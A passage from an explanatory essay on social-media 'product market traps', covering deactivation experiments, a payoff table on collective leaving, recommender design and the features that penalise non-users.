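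On real platforms these sources are hard to separate. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, for example, X's algorithm prompted users to follow accounts, and those follows became part of the network. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) tries to separate the sources in a simulation by combining four kinds of platform, modelled on Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok, with two ways of ordering posts.

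Trials that pay individuals to deactivate their accounts cannot measure the harm of a product's existence. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks while their friends stay gains free time but may also miss invitations, and the trial measures only the net effect. The small benefits that Allcott and colleagues found could therefore understate what people would gain by leaving together. Testing this would require randomising whole schools or towns, and even then some contacts would be outside the group. In the Instagram study, students estimated that 40% of their mutual friends on the app were not fellow students.

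### Would maximising total welfare help?

A platform could aim for the highest total welfare instead of what is best for each user when the others don't change their behaviour. In the example of the friends, total welfare is highest if everyone leaves. The sceptic is right that a fully aligned target would include such effects, but the platform would still have to find the better outcome and bring it about.

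Finding it by experiment would be difficult. Suppose the example involves a large group, and a share s of them stay. Staying gives a person s and leaving gives them 2 − 5s, which matches the earlier table when everyone else stays or everyone else leaves.

| Share who have left | Each person who stays gets | Each person who has left gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | −2.5 | 0.56 |
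| 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| Everyone | – | 2 | 2 |

If a platform persuaded 10% of its users to leave, average welfare would fall by almost half, and the platform would presumably stop. Average welfare would exceed its starting level only after more than five sixths of users had left. A company that tests changes on small samples and keeps those that raise total welfare would therefore never reach that point. To do so, it would need to know how people would fare in a situation that none of them has experienced since joining.

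The platform would also need enough control to move everyone at once. It could close at night, but users might go to a rival app and end up in the same trap there. They might also be tempted to return. Students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok after the researchers had asked others to leave, and Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the trap may resemble a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person gains by staying whatever the others do. If a friend who stayed alone got 3 instead of 0, the first person to return would gain 1, and the agreement to leave would not hold. The evidence for a Prisoner's Dilemma is not conclusive, because students would still have had contacts on the app outside their university.

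A shutdown justified by total welfare would also harm the 40% of TikTok users in the study whom the app had not made worse off.

The platform has much more control over content. Suppose the friends are choosing between a series that everybody is discussing and programmes that suit them better, with the same payoffs as before. A recommender that chooses for each friend separately will keep suggesting the series. One that compares whole sets of recommendations could switch all the friends together, if the platform knew how much of the series' appeal came from others watching it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found a similar advantage in a setting where AI agents competed over shared resources such as calendars and budgets. One agent acting for all users produced better group outcomes than a team with one agent per user. As a personal assistant, the single agent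 fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as the team did.

Platforms could also make it easier for a user to leave alone. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by Bursztyn and colleagues, notes that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account. Such features can increase demand by making non-users worse off. If they lowered the payoff from leaving alone from −3 to −5, each friend would need 6 instead of 4 in compensation to leave, and the app would look more valuable although nobody enjoyed it more. Opening posts and invitations to non-users would do the reverse. If the payoff from leaving alone rose to 1.5, each friend could leave without waiting for the others.

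The brief also discusses taxes and voluntary breaks that groups take together. Taxes would help non-users but could make the app less useful to those who stay. Some of the brief's authors founded Nomo, a company that organises group breaks, so they have a commercial interest in that solution. But these breaks do let people find out what life is like when their friends are offline too, which they can't learn from their own past behaviour or the platform's data.
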